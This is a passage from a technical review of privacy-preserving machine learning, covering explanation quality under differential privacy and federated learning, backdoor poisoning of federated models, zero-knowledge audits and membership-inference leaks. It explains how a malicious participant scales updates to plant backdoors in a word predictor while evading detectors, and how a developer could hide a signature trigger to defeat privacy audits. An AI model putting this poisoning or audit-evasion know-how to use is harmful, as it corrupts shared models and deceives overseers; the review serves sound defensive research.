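Saifullah and colleagues found that federated learning by itself did little harm to explanations and often made explanation maps smoother. Averaging the participants' models may remove some of each model's quirks. But the researchers divided each dataset evenly, so all participants held similar data. In real use, participants' data may differ, as when one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly cancer patients.

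Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, trained a network to detect deepfakes, or manipulated videos of faces. They divided the training images between five simulated participants and used a number, α, to control how evenly. At α = 1 the participants had fairly similar mixtures, while at α = 0.1 a participant might have almost nothing but one kind of manipulation. The last column of the table gives the rough share of important pixels that each federated model's Grad-CAM maps had in common with those of the centrally trained model. These shares are calculated from the published overlap scores. Each map marks its top fifth of pixels as important, so unrelated maps would share about 20%.

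| Training | Accuracy | Faithfulness (AOPC) | Important pixels shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 97.3% | 0.069 | – |
| Federated, α = 1 | 96.7% | 0.166 | 68% |
| Federated, α = 0.5 | 95.3% | 0.108 | 71% |
| Federated, α = 0.3 | 94.4% | 0.049 | 70% |
| Federated, α = 0.1 | 78.4% | −0.010 | 23% |

Explanations broke down only when the participants' data differed strongly. The federated models scored higher than the central model at moderate differences and slightly lower at α = 0.3. Extending training at α = 0.1 from 10 to 30 rounds barely changed the overlap.

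The explanations broke down at α = 0.1, where the model itself also failed. The source collection contains five manipulated videos for every real one. If the test images have the same proportions, a detector that always answered "fake" would be right about 83% of the time, more often than this model. Shahid and Mehboob take the negative faithfulness score as a sign that the maps were misleading. But the score also varied much less between images than for the other models, which suggests that this model's confidence hardly changed whichever parts of an image were hidden.

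The apparent benefit at α = 1 and 0.5 is also uncertain. The test hides more and more of the image until nothing is left, so the score depends partly on how each model responds to a blank image. The study also reports a perfect rank correlation between α and the loss of faithfulness, with a less than 0.1% probability of occurring by chance. But four values of α can be ordered in 24 ways, and only one is a perfect match in the expected direction, so the true probability is about 4%.

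The table is also relevant to the control missing from Manna and Sett's study. No model in the table used differential privacy, yet pairs of models with accuracies of 94% or more disagreed on about three in ten of the most important pixels, so some disagreement between maps is evidently normal.

Saifullah and colleagues also found that combining differential privacy with federated learning often gave better maps than differential privacy alone, and they recommend the combination. Much of this benefit could come from weaker privacy. On the artificial images with known explanations, the ResNet-50 had ε = 4.6 with differential privacy alone and ε = 60 in the combination, and the other two networks also had a much larger ε in the combination. The combination did better on the infidelity measure for several of the time series datasets where both settings used ε = 5, which is a fairer comparison.

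They also suggest considering federated learning before differential privacy where appropriate. But a federated model can still leak its training data, so a developer who chooses it for better maps gives up the privacy guarantee that differential privacy provides.

### Adversarial training has a different effect

Adversarial training tends to concentrate attribution maps on fewer pixels, while differential privacy tends to spread them out. Ilyas and colleagues' theory would predict the effect of adversarial training. A network that has learned to ignore fragile patterns relies more on features people can see, so a faithful map of it should make more sense to them.

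Bhusal and colleagues measured the effect on three image collections, including ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also tried to stabilize the maps by adding a small block that blurs the activity in an early layer during adversarial training. Each cell below gives the results for simple gradient maps under ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with blurring.

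| Images | Concentration (higher is more concentrated) | Instability relative to output (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps more concentrated and left them about as faithful as before, or slightly more so. The maps also changed less when the researchers added random noise to the image. However, the measure of instability got worse. Bhusal and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which explanations can change noticeably while the model's scores barely change.

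Part of this may come from the measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the model's scores. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's map by 10% and its scores by 2 points, a ratio of 5. If the same noise changes a robust network's map by 6% and its scores by only 0.5 points, the ratio is 12. The robust network's map changes less, but its ratio is worse because adversarial training has reduced the change in its scores even more. The change in the map probably matters more than the ratio to a person who sees two almost identical images with different maps.

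The blurring block reduced the instability on all three datasets, though by only 0.01 on CIFAR-10. In a survey of 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, maps from ordinary networks scored 2.08 out of 5 for giving enough information to understand a decision. Adversarial training raised this score to 2.99, and blurring raised it to 3.33. Shown all three maps side by side, 58% of the students preferred the version with blurring. People's preferences are not evidence that a map is faithful, since a tidy map can misrepresent how the network reached its decision.

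The changes that made the maps clearer also lowered accuracy on unaltered photos, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. None of these networks was trained privately, so the experiment does not show whether adversarial training or blurring would also make a private network's maps clearer.

### Models that people can read directly

Another way to get reliable explanations is to use a model simple enough to understand without a separate explanation method. Ferry and colleagues give decision trees and short lists of rules as common examples, but note that nobody has a precise definition of how small such a model must be.

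Harder, Bauer and Park (2019), in *Interpretable and Differentially Private Predictions*, designed a model of this kind for private training. Each class has several linear formulas, and the class score is a weighted average of their results:

score = Σ s_m × (w_m·x + b_m), with s_m proportional to exp(β × (w_m·x + b_m)).

The weights s_m add up to one, and β determines how strongly the average favours the formula with the highest result. If two formulas give 4 and 1 and β is 1, their weights are 95% and 5%, so the first almost entirely determines the score. The explanation is then the list of numbers w_m in that formula. For pictures of clothes, these lists form recognisable templates, such as the outline of a coat. People can also inspect the lists without an input to see which patterns the model uses to identify each class.

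The researchers trained this model with the same clipping and noise as DP-SGD. The task was to tell apart four combinations of high blood pressure, diabetes and fatty liver in 100,140 hospital records with 62 measurements each. The model has only 504 parameters when it uses two formulas per class.

| Model | Privacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | None | 84.0% |
| Linear formulas | None | 82.8% |
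| Linear formulas | ε ≈ 1.5 | 82.0% |
| Linear formulas | ε ≈ 0.2 | 79.8% |

Private training at ε ≈ 1.5 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and using the model instead of a neural network lowered it only slightly more. On MNIST digits, the model was 94.2% accurate at ε = 2, close to the 95% that private neural networks had reached by then.

A list of the model's weights is a faithful explanation because the model computes its predictions from them. The list can still be an unreliable guide to the disease, because a weight may be large only because of the noise added in private training. With ε below 0.1, the hospital model spread its weights over many more measurements, whereas with weaker privacy it concentrated on a few. A doctor who read the list would correctly learn which measurements the model used, but some of them would have no medical meaning.

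Readable explanations are more difficult to get for images. Harder and colleagues compressed each picture into 300 random mixtures of its pixels to reduce the number of parameters that needed noise. This made the privately trained model more accurate but its templates difficult to read. The templates became clearer when the researchers removed the compression, and clearer still when they weakened the privacy guarantee by raising ε from 2 to 5.2. A privately trained neural network's attribution maps for the same pictures were worse, with hardly any visible connection to the input.

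A more recent option for tables of data is the Explainable Boosting Machine, for which Nori and co-workers developed a private training method. Ezzeddine and colleagues describe it as interpretable and as accurate as the best available models. For tasks like the hospital records, a private model that people can read may therefore be a better choice than a private neural network with a separate explanation method. It is less realistic for X-rays or text, where simple models usually lose too much accuracy.

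The experiments above used classifiers and anomaly detectors for images, time series and tables, so they give no direct evidence about private language models such as VaultGemma. Researchers often study language models with sparse autoencoders and other tools for finding features inside the network, rather than with attribution maps. Noise in training could make those features harder to separate, and clipping could remove the rarest ones. A convincing test would compare a private language model with at least two ordinary ones that had similar accuracy but different random starts, to distinguish the effect of privacy from normal variation between models.

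## What can no longer be checked when data and updates are hidden?

Hiding training data and updates also hides problems that a developer or auditor would normally look for. The server in a federated system cannot inspect an update for signs of poisoning, and nobody can measure a model's accuracy for a group without knowing who belongs to it. Customers have to trust the developer's claim that training was private. Cryptographic proofs can restore some of these checks, but so far only for small models or for narrow claims about large ones.

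### Poisoned updates under secure aggregation

With secure aggregation, the server in federated learning sees only the sum of the participants' updates. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how a malicious participant can exploit this. In each round, the server computes

new model = G + (η/n) × Σ (L_i − G),

where G is the current model, L_i the version that participant i trained, n the total number of participants and η a setting that the server chooses. In the experiments n/η was 100, so the server divided every participant's change by 100. Late in training, the honest changes roughly cancel out. An attacker who wants the shared model to become X therefore submits

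G + (n/η) × (X − G).

Suppose a parameter is at 2.00 and the attacker wants it at 2.03. The attacker reports 5.00, a change of 3, which the server shrinks to 0.03.

The researchers trained X to do the normal task well but make a few chosen mistakes, such as labelling green cars as birds or suggesting "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". A single submission raised the model's accuracy on the attacker's task to almost 100% without changing its accuracy on the normal task. The effect then faded, but even a weak backdoor in the word predictor lasted more than 20 rounds.

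An attacker who controls several participants can keep renewing the backdoor. In the word prediction test, which had about 80,000 participants, controlling 8 was enough to reach an average accuracy of 50% on the attacker's task. An attacker who only poisoned the training data needed at least 50 times as many. The paper gives the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5% of participants, about 2,000, in another.

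Secure aggregation is only part of the reason the server misses such attacks. Without it, the server would notice an update 100 times too long, but an attacker can also train the backdoored model to look normal. Honest updates vary widely because users' data do, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues' disguised updates got past fairly sophisticated detectors. Giving up secure aggregation would expose every user's update and might stop only the cruder attacks. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that existing detectors compare the length or direction of individual updates, which secure aggregation hides, and proposes a way to detect backdoors without giving it up.

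Differential privacy for whole participants offers some protection because it clips each participant's update and adds noise to the average. In tests with 1,000 participants per round, the attack still worked for some sentences when the attacker controlled 5% of participants. Clipping and noise strong enough to stop it also made the model much worse at predicting words. With this many attackers, differential privacy's mathematical limit on poisoning is meaningless unless ε is very small.

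### Proving that a hidden update is small

A server can limit the length of an update without seeing it. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else. Each participant first sends a commitment to every number in the update, which is a code that hides the number but prevents the participant from changing it later. The participant then proves that the committed update is within the server's limit, and the server discards any update whose proof fails.

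A suitable limit stopped every single-round attack the researchers tried. They also tested an attacker who took part in every round, with the limit set at 1.5 times the median length of an update. This attack succeeded less than 10% of the time when it targeted a common kind of image, such as an ordinary 7 that the attacker wanted the model to read as a 1. Its success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds when the target was a 7 written in the European style. Few honest participants have such images, so their updates do little to correct the mistake.

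Limiting how much a model memorises, for example with differential privacy, should make these attacks harder, but it would also make the model worse at recognising genuine rare examples.

The proofs require a lot of computation and bandwidth. Producing one for an update with 262,000 parameters took about 155 seconds on a powerful computer and about eight minutes on a weaker one. Each participant's upload grew from about 1 MB to between 51 and 75 MB, depending on how the server measured length.

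If the limit applies to each parameter separately, the server can save time by checking a random sample, chosen after the participant has committed to the update. If an attack needs 0.5% of the parameters to exceed the limit, a sample of about 3,700 would miss all of them less than once in 100 million attempts. Sampling cut the powerful computer's time from 154 to 9 seconds but did not reduce the upload.

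A malicious participant can also send inconsistent masks, which corrupt the sum. RoFL detects this but has to abandon the round. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) avoids abandoning the round by computing on encrypted updates. Participants encrypt their updates so that adding the encrypted values produces an encryption of their sum, and each participant proves that it correctly encrypted a permitted update. The server drops anyone whose proof fails and adds up the rest, and a committee of participants helps it decrypt only the total.

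Armadillo needs three rounds of messages per sum, compared with 9 to 13 for the best earlier system with the same protection. Fewer rounds save time because the server has to wait for slow phones in each one. In simulations with 1,000 participants, a sum took 37 to 55 seconds, while the earlier system took at least 203 to 341. The tests went up to only about 16,000 parameters, and the design is not meant for large language models. Neither system can check whether an update within the limit is honest.

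### Tracing a mistake to its source

When a model makes a serious mistake, its developer may want to know which training records caused it, a task called data attribution. The most direct method is to retrain the model without a record and see whether the mistake disappears. Differential privacy limits how much this can reveal, because it is designed to make the results with and without any one record nearly the same.

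Let p be the probability that training with the record produces a model that makes the mistake, and q the probability without it. Leaving δ aside, the definition requires p ≤ e^ε × q, and the same limit applies to the probabilities of not making the mistake. Together these give

p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

At ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of a mistake by at most 5 percentage points, for example from 47.5% to 52.5%. A developer would need about 1,600 training runs with the record and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the 5% significance level. At ε = 1, the largest possible difference is 46 points, and about 15 runs of each kind would be enough to detect it. At ε = 8, the limit is over 99.9 points, so the guarantee hardly restricts one record's effect.

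This is less of a loss than it seems, because if ε is small, no single record can be the main cause of a mistake. A group of records can still have a large effect, since the limit on influence weakens with each record added to the group. If a faulty scanner produced 500 bad X-rays, the developer can remove all 500, retrain and look for a difference. For a private model, documenting where each batch of data came from is therefore more useful than computing influence scores for individual records.

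Retraining takes a lot of compute, so developers often estimate a record's influence from gradients instead. One approach sums, over the training steps, how well the record's gradient lines up with the gradient of the mistaken example. These estimates need adjusting for DP-SGD. If clipping shortened a gradient from length 50 to length 1, a method that assumes ordinary training will overstate the record's influence at that step by a factor of 50. Some of a private model's behaviour also comes from the added noise and can't be attributed to any record.

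*Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculates a separate ε for each record. A record whose gradients are always small can change the model less than the general guarantee allows, so its ε is lower. Each ε bounds how much a record could influence the model but does not estimate how much it actually influenced a given answer.

A developer who holds the data can study internally how training records influence the model's answers without weakening the published model's privacy guarantee. But publishing the results can reveal private information. For example, telling a customer that an answer came mainly from one patient's record would reveal that the patient was in the training data. In a federated system with secure aggregation, the developer has neither the records nor the individual updates, so it cannot identify the participant who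 caused a problem, even internally.

### Unequal accuracy across groups

DP-SGD can make a model much less accurate for a small group without noticeably changing its overall accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) demonstrated this with MNIST digits in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. They compared the 8s with the 2s, two digits the network rarely confuses.

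| Training | Accuracy on "8" (500 images) | Accuracy on "2" (about 6,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 6.23 | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone lowered accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, and so did noise alone. Combining them caused the large drop. A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and the network needed their large gradients to learn the digit. Clipping shrank those gradients, and the noise then obscured much of what remained. Without clipping, the gradients stayed large enough to stand out from the noise.

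An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the drop from 97% to 77% on the digit 8. If 8s are as rare in use as they were in training, that drop lowers overall accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a network to classify gender from photos of 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces. Private training lowered accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. The test set had the same proportions, so only about 83 of its 5,000 faces were darker-skinned, too few to measure the size of the gap precisely. On tweets, private training lowered accuracy more for African-American English than for standard American English.

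Training settings affect the size of the gap. Larger batches narrowed it in the MNIST test, but they also raised ε. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried different combinations of clipping limit and noise at the same ε and reported the best result for each. With these settings, the gap was still at least 20 points, compared with less than 3 for ordinary training, and longer training did not close it.

Private training does not always reduce accuracy most for the smallest group. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one test in which accuracy fell by 7 points for the well-represented classes and by 68 for the underrepresented one, but on two datasets of personal records, Adult and Dutch, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy. The paper suggests that the effect also depends on the type of model, the privacy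 method and the complexity of each group's data. Xu and Chen's theory, in which noise does most damage to faint or rare patterns, likewise implies that a small group with clear patterns may lose little.

The choice of privacy method may matter as much as the settings. Ferry and colleagues cite evidence that PATE causes smaller differences between groups than DP-SGD at similar privacy levels. PATE trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data and uses their noisy votes to label examples for a "student" model.

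The groups with the lowest accuracy can also have the weakest privacy. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* averaged the individual values of ε by class and found that cats, the CIFAR-10 class with the lowest accuracy, had an average ε 44.2% higher than cars, the class with the highest. On a set of face photos, the gap in ε between the racial groups with the lowest and highest accuracy was 35.1%. Readers can't see these differences when a developer publishes only one ε for the whole model.

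### Fairness audits without group labels

To find such gaps, an auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to. Under differential privacy, a developer who already has these labels keeps them but is limited in what it can publish about them. In federated learning the labels may stay on people's devices, and many companies never collect them.

Encrypted computation can help when one party has the decisions and another has the labels. Suppose a bank wants to know its approval rate for a minority group without learning who belongs to it. Each applicant encrypts a 1 if they belong and a 0 if they don't. The bank adds up the encrypted numbers for all applicants and separately for those it approved, and an independent body with the key decrypts only the two totals. If the totals are 50 and 20, the approval rate for the group is 40%. The bank could still cheat by leaving out rejected applicants,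 so it would also have to prove that it included everyone.

An exact total can reveal something about one person, especially in a small group, so the independent body may add noise to it. The usual differentially private noise for a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε, or 14 people at ε = 0.1. If the group's size is public, the error in its approval rate would typically be 28 percentage points for a group of 50 and 0.3 points for a group of 5,000. A private audit is therefore least reliable for small groups, which DP-SGD is also most likely to harm.

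Developers with group labels can instead limit unfairness during private training. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of DP-SGD that does this. At each step, it counts the model's predictions for every group in the batch, adds noise to the counts, and uses them to push the model towards meeting a limit on the gap between groups, such as a difference of at most 5 percentage points in approval rates. Each person adds only 1 in total to the table of counts, so moderate noise is enough, and the same noisy table can be used for every fairness rule.

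The method worked with 18 rules for different groups on employment data and with a neural network trained on photos of faces. It can keep a gap below a chosen limit, but exact equality is generally impossible under differential privacy. It also needs group labels throughout training, so a company without them cannot use it.

### Testing a privacy claim with planted records

Nobody can tell from a finished model's parameters whether its developer added the promised noise. Auditors therefore plant records and test whether they can detect them:

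1. Choose a record that should affect the model strongly, such as an image with a wrong label.
2. Train many models with the record and many without it.
3. Guess from each model, or from its answers, whether its training data included the record.
4. Calculate the smallest ε that is consistent with the results.

If the auditor correctly detects the record in a share t of the models that had it, and wrongly reports it in a share f of the others, then

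ε ≥ ln((t − δ) / f).

With t = 40%, f = 2% and a negligible δ, the true ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. A developer who claimed ε = 1 must have made a mistake or lied.

The number of training runs limits what an audit can show. Suppose the auditor guesses correctly for all 1,000 models trained with the record and all 1,000 trained without it. At 95% confidence, the true rate of false alarms could still be 0.3%, so the audit could not show that ε is above about 5.8. To save time, an auditor can test many records in a single run, flipping a coin to decide whether to include each one. At ε = 1, the auditor should guess correctly for at most 73% of the records on average, so 800 correct guesses out of 1,000 would be very unlikely.

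These audits can disprove a privacy claim but cannot confirm it, because a better test might find a larger leak. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is worse when the developer is dishonest. In its example, the developer's software checks a few positions in each dataset for a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. The software trains without privacy if it finds a valid signature and exactly as promised if it doesn't.

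An auditor without the key cannot produce the signature, so every test gives the same results as software without the hidden signature check. The developer could put the same check in the finished model, which would then reveal its training data to anyone who sends a signed query. An auditor who can only submit inputs and study the results cannot rule this out, however many tests they run.

### The step that proofs and audits missed

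Honest developers can also publish a wrong ε, because the usual proof for DP-SGD leaves out the division that follows the noisy sum. Wang and colleagues found that most earlier audits had also left it out. Many of those audits reported no violations, but they had tested a simpler procedure than the one developers were using.

The error can be large. In some of the cases that Wang and colleagues analysed, an attacker sees the result of a single training step and detects half of the records that were in the data. The old proof puts this attacker's false alarm rate above 40%, but the corrected rate is below 20%.

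The size of the leak also depends on the software version. Wang and colleagues found that version 0.13.0 of Opacus, Meta's library for private training, divides by the actual number of examples in the batch, versions 0.14 to 1.4 by the expected number, and version 1.5 by the expected number rounded down. To check a published ε, an outsider therefore needs to know the developer's Opacus version as well as the noise level, batch size and number of steps.

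### Proving that training was private

A developer could give outsiders stronger evidence by proving that each step of private training was correct, without revealing the data or the model. For DP-SGD, this means proving that the batches were random, that the gradients were correct and clipped, and that the noise came from the correct Gaussian distribution. Checking these steps takes about as much computation as the training did, and cryptography makes each operation far slower. One earlier system took about 100 hours to do this for a simple classifier of MNIST digits.

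Bell and colleagues reduced this to 3 hours on a laptop for a comparable task by changing the training method. Their method works only for convex models, such as logistic regression, whose loss has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. For these models, checking a solution is much easier than finding it, because the gradient at the minimum must be close to zero.

The developer trains in phases, using half of the data, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. In each phase, the developer finds the parameters that minimise the average loss plus a penalty for moving away from the previous solution, and adds noise to them. The penalty limits how far any one record can shift the parameters, so the developer knows how much noise to add.

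The checker has to verify one gradient per record and one set of noise per phase. For 60,000 records, that makes 16 sets of noise, compared with 10,000 for DP-SGD with 10,000 steps. This shortcut does not work for neural networks because they are not convex.

Even a complete proof of this kind would only show that the developer followed a stated procedure. If the privacy analysis of that procedure is wrong, as it was for DP-SGD, the proof would certify the wrong ε.

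### Proving what a hidden model can do

Proofs of ordinary training are also slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an image classifier, so 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) speeds this up for language models by covering only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters. Each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. Anyone can then check the proof of the whole run on a laptop in less than a fifth of a second.

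Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving training by proving something about the finished model instead:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the average loss or the gap in loss between two groups.
2. The developer commits to the model's parameters.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves that the reported result is correct.

Because the developer commits to a model before seeing the test texts, it cannot adjust the model to pass the test. The auditor learns the result but not the parameters. An auditor can therefore audit a secret model for fairness if it has test texts with group labels.

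The costs of these proofs vary widely:

| What the developer proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Private training (Bell and colleagues) | Logistic regression on MNIST-sized data | 3 hours |
| Fine-tuning (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | Language model, added parameters only | 17–31 seconds per step |
| A test result (Liang and colleagues) | Language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds |
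| A test result (Liang and colleagues) | Language model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

The times for test results come from benchmarks of a language model's main operations on 512-token texts, so a full audit with many texts would take longer. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with its parameters rounded to whole numbers on a fixed scale, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

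Developers can also prove mathematical guarantees about a hidden model, which a customer could in principle check without seeing the model. *Certified but Private* (2026) proves limits on how far a network's outputs can move when its input changes, the kind used to certify robustness. The proof took 45 seconds, but for an MNIST network with three layers of 20 neurons each, which is far smaller than networks in commercial use.

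Testing a finished model does not show which data the developer used or whether training was private. In ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to the training data and the model's parameters, and proves that training on those data produced the model. Auditors can later request any calculation on the hidden data and model, such as the number of training records from a certain group, and receive the answer with a proof.

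These proofs apply only to what the developer committed to. A developer could commit to one model and serve customers another, unless it also proves that each answer came from the committed model, which requires extra computation for every query. The developer could also falsify group labels or remove embarrassing records before committing to the data, and the proof would still be valid. To detect that, an auditor needs evidence from outside the system, such as the original hospital files or a survey of the people concerned.

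## Do robust or transparent models give more away to attackers?

Robust or transparent models often reveal more to attackers, but not always. Adversarial training usually makes it easier to tell which images a classifier was trained on, but the effect is much smaller if the classifier resists attacks on new images almost as well as on its training images. Some explanations reveal training records, private details about the person whose case is being explained, or enough about the model for a competitor to copy it.

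### Why robust training leaves a clearer trace

Membership inference exploits differences between a model's behaviour on its training examples and on new ones. Ordinary training teaches a model to give the right answer at each training image, while adversarial training teaches it to give that answer everywhere within r of the image. A large network can learn to give stable answers around its training images but not around new ones.

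In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found that under a PGD attack with r = 8/255, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 96.1% of its training images correctly but only 46.6% of test images. Someone could use this gap to infer which images were in the training set, by attacking each image and guessing that it was if the network still classified it correctly. With equal numbers of training and test images, the guess would be right for 96.1% of training images and 53.4% of test images, or 74.7% overall. The same method would do no better than chance on their ordinary network, which misclassified every attacked image.

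Even on unaltered images, the robust network's confidence revealed more about whether an image had been in the training set. A simple threshold on confidence in the right label was correct 74.9% of the time for the robust network and 57.4% for the ordinary one. The researchers also removed 60 training images, ten at a time, and retrained both networks. The robust network's confidence on the removed images changed more, so each image had influenced it more.

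### Six defences and three datasets

Song and colleagues tested three forms of adversarial training and three verifiable defences, which minimise a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of training on the examples an attack finds. The table shows the accuracy of the best membership inference attack in their main tests, where guessing would give 50%. The perturbation limit r was 8/255 for faces and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for Fashion MNIST.

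| Training | Yale faces | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Adversarial, with a penalty on distance instead of a fixed limit | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial, matching outputs on original and attacked images | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Verifiable, duality | 64.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Verifiable, abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | – |
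| Verifiable, interval bounds | 76.1% | 52.7% | – |

The paper concludes that all six defences make a model more vulnerable to membership inference. This is true for the faces, but on Fashion MNIST the three verifiable defences reduced the attack's accuracy almost to chance. Networks trained with those defences fitted their training data poorly (75% to 90% accuracy), so they leaked little about it. The verifiable methods could not handle the large network used for CIFAR-10. When the researchers trained a smaller one on a fifth of the images, the duality method fitted the training data well, and attack accuracy rose from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%.

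Models with stronger protection against adversarial examples also leaked more. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, the best attack was correct 66.5% of the time at r = 2/255, 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255. Accuracy also varied widely between classes. An attack that pushed each image towards all nine wrong labels was 90.6% accurate for cats and 68.9% for cars.

Adversarial training also raised attack accuracy outside image classification, from 55.4% to 60.1% on smartphone motion data. PixelDP, whose differential privacy guarantee covers pixels rather than training records, also increased leakage.

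These figures show what an attacker could achieve with the best possible confidence threshold, which a real attacker would have to estimate from shadow models. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how many people an attacker could identify with near certainty. In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) recommend reporting the share of members an attack finds while wrongly flagging at most 1%, or preferably 0.1%, of non-members.

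### Does better generalisation stop the leak?

If the leak comes from the gap between attacked training images and attacked test images, closing that gap should reduce the leak. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a loss term that makes the network's scores for attacked images, taken together, resemble its scores for unaltered ones.

| PGD training | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, test images | Membership inference |
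|---|---|---|---|
| Yale faces | 99.0% | 77.6% | 68.8% |
| Yale faces, extra term | 99.3% | 88.5% | 63.1% |
| Fashion MNIST | 96.9% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| Fashion MNIST, extra term | 81.6% | 78.7% | 51.5% |

On the faces, the extra term halved the gap and removed less than half of the additional leak. On Fashion MNIST, it nearly closed the gap, and the robust network then leaked less than the ordinary one, whose membership inference figure was 57.1%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by about four points.

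*Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020) found that membership inference accuracy rose with the strength of robust training across its models, and describes privacy and robustness as a trade-off. This agrees with Song's results for different values of r, but the Fashion MNIST network shows that a model can be both more robust and more private than an ordinary one. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) treats the problem as overfitting that depends on both r and the amount of training data, so collecting more data may also help.

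Better generalisation does not provide a privacy guarantee, however. A developer who needs one can combine adversarial training with DP-SGD, with the loss of accuracy that Bu and Zhang measured.

### What explanations reveal about training records

A gradient map can reveal a model's confidence even if the service hides it. For example, if a two-class model's score is p = S(w·x), where S is the logistic function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1), the gradient with respect to the input x is p(1 − p) × w. The weights are multiplied by 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and by 0.24 at p = 0.6, so the map's values are about 24 times as large at the lower confidence. Training pushes the decision boundary away from the training examples, so small values suggest that an input was in the training data.

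In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) turned this into an attack that guesses an example was in the training data when the values in its map vary little. The attack worked on two of six datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training / test data | Did the gradient attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 600 | 100% / 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% / 52% | Yes |
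| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 97% / 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 93% / 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 127 | 64% / 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 24 | 85% / 85% | No |

The patient and income models had hardly overfitted, so there was little for an attacker to find. The image models had overfitted badly, but their gradients varied too much from one picture to the next for the attack to use. Explanations also added nothing when the attacker already knew the model's loss on the record. Explanations are therefore most dangerous when a service releases them with a label but withholds its scores.

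Integrated gradients leaked somewhat less than plain gradients. The attacks on SmoothGrad and LIME did no better than guessing. However, the LIME test was small, and the plain gradient attack also failed in it on the purchase data, so only the Texas result shows a clear difference between LIME and gradients. Shokri, Strobel and Zick suspect that these methods seem private because they query the model on altered inputs unlike its training data. They regard this as a flaw, since a faithful explanation of a model that has memorised its training labels should reflect that memorisation.

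A later attack did succeed with these methods. Oksuz and colleagues describe how Liu and co-workers used seven kinds of explanation, including LIME and SmoothGrad, to choose which parts of an image to disturb, then measured how the model's confidence fell. On CIFAR-100, the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 91.5% to 93.1% of the time. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it found 2.2% to 3.7% of members. The attack also beat older ones when it chose regions without an explanation, so the explanations account for only part of its success.

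Explanations that show similar training cases leak training data much more directly. Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested a method that returns the training records with the most influence on an answer. When the method returned five records, the explanations for 63% of the patients in the hospital training data included the patient's own record. An attacker who sees the queried record in its own explanation knows for certain that it was in the training data. A sequence of chosen queries recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 pictures in one set of dog and fish images.

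People with unusual records were often more exposed. Children under ten made up only 0.2% of the hospital data, or about four in each training set of 2,000, but all of them appeared in their own explanations. In the census data, 40% of Asian and Pacific Islander people appeared in their own explanations, compared with 21% of people overall and 16% of Black people, so belonging to a minority did not always increase the risk.

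### Copying a model through its explanations

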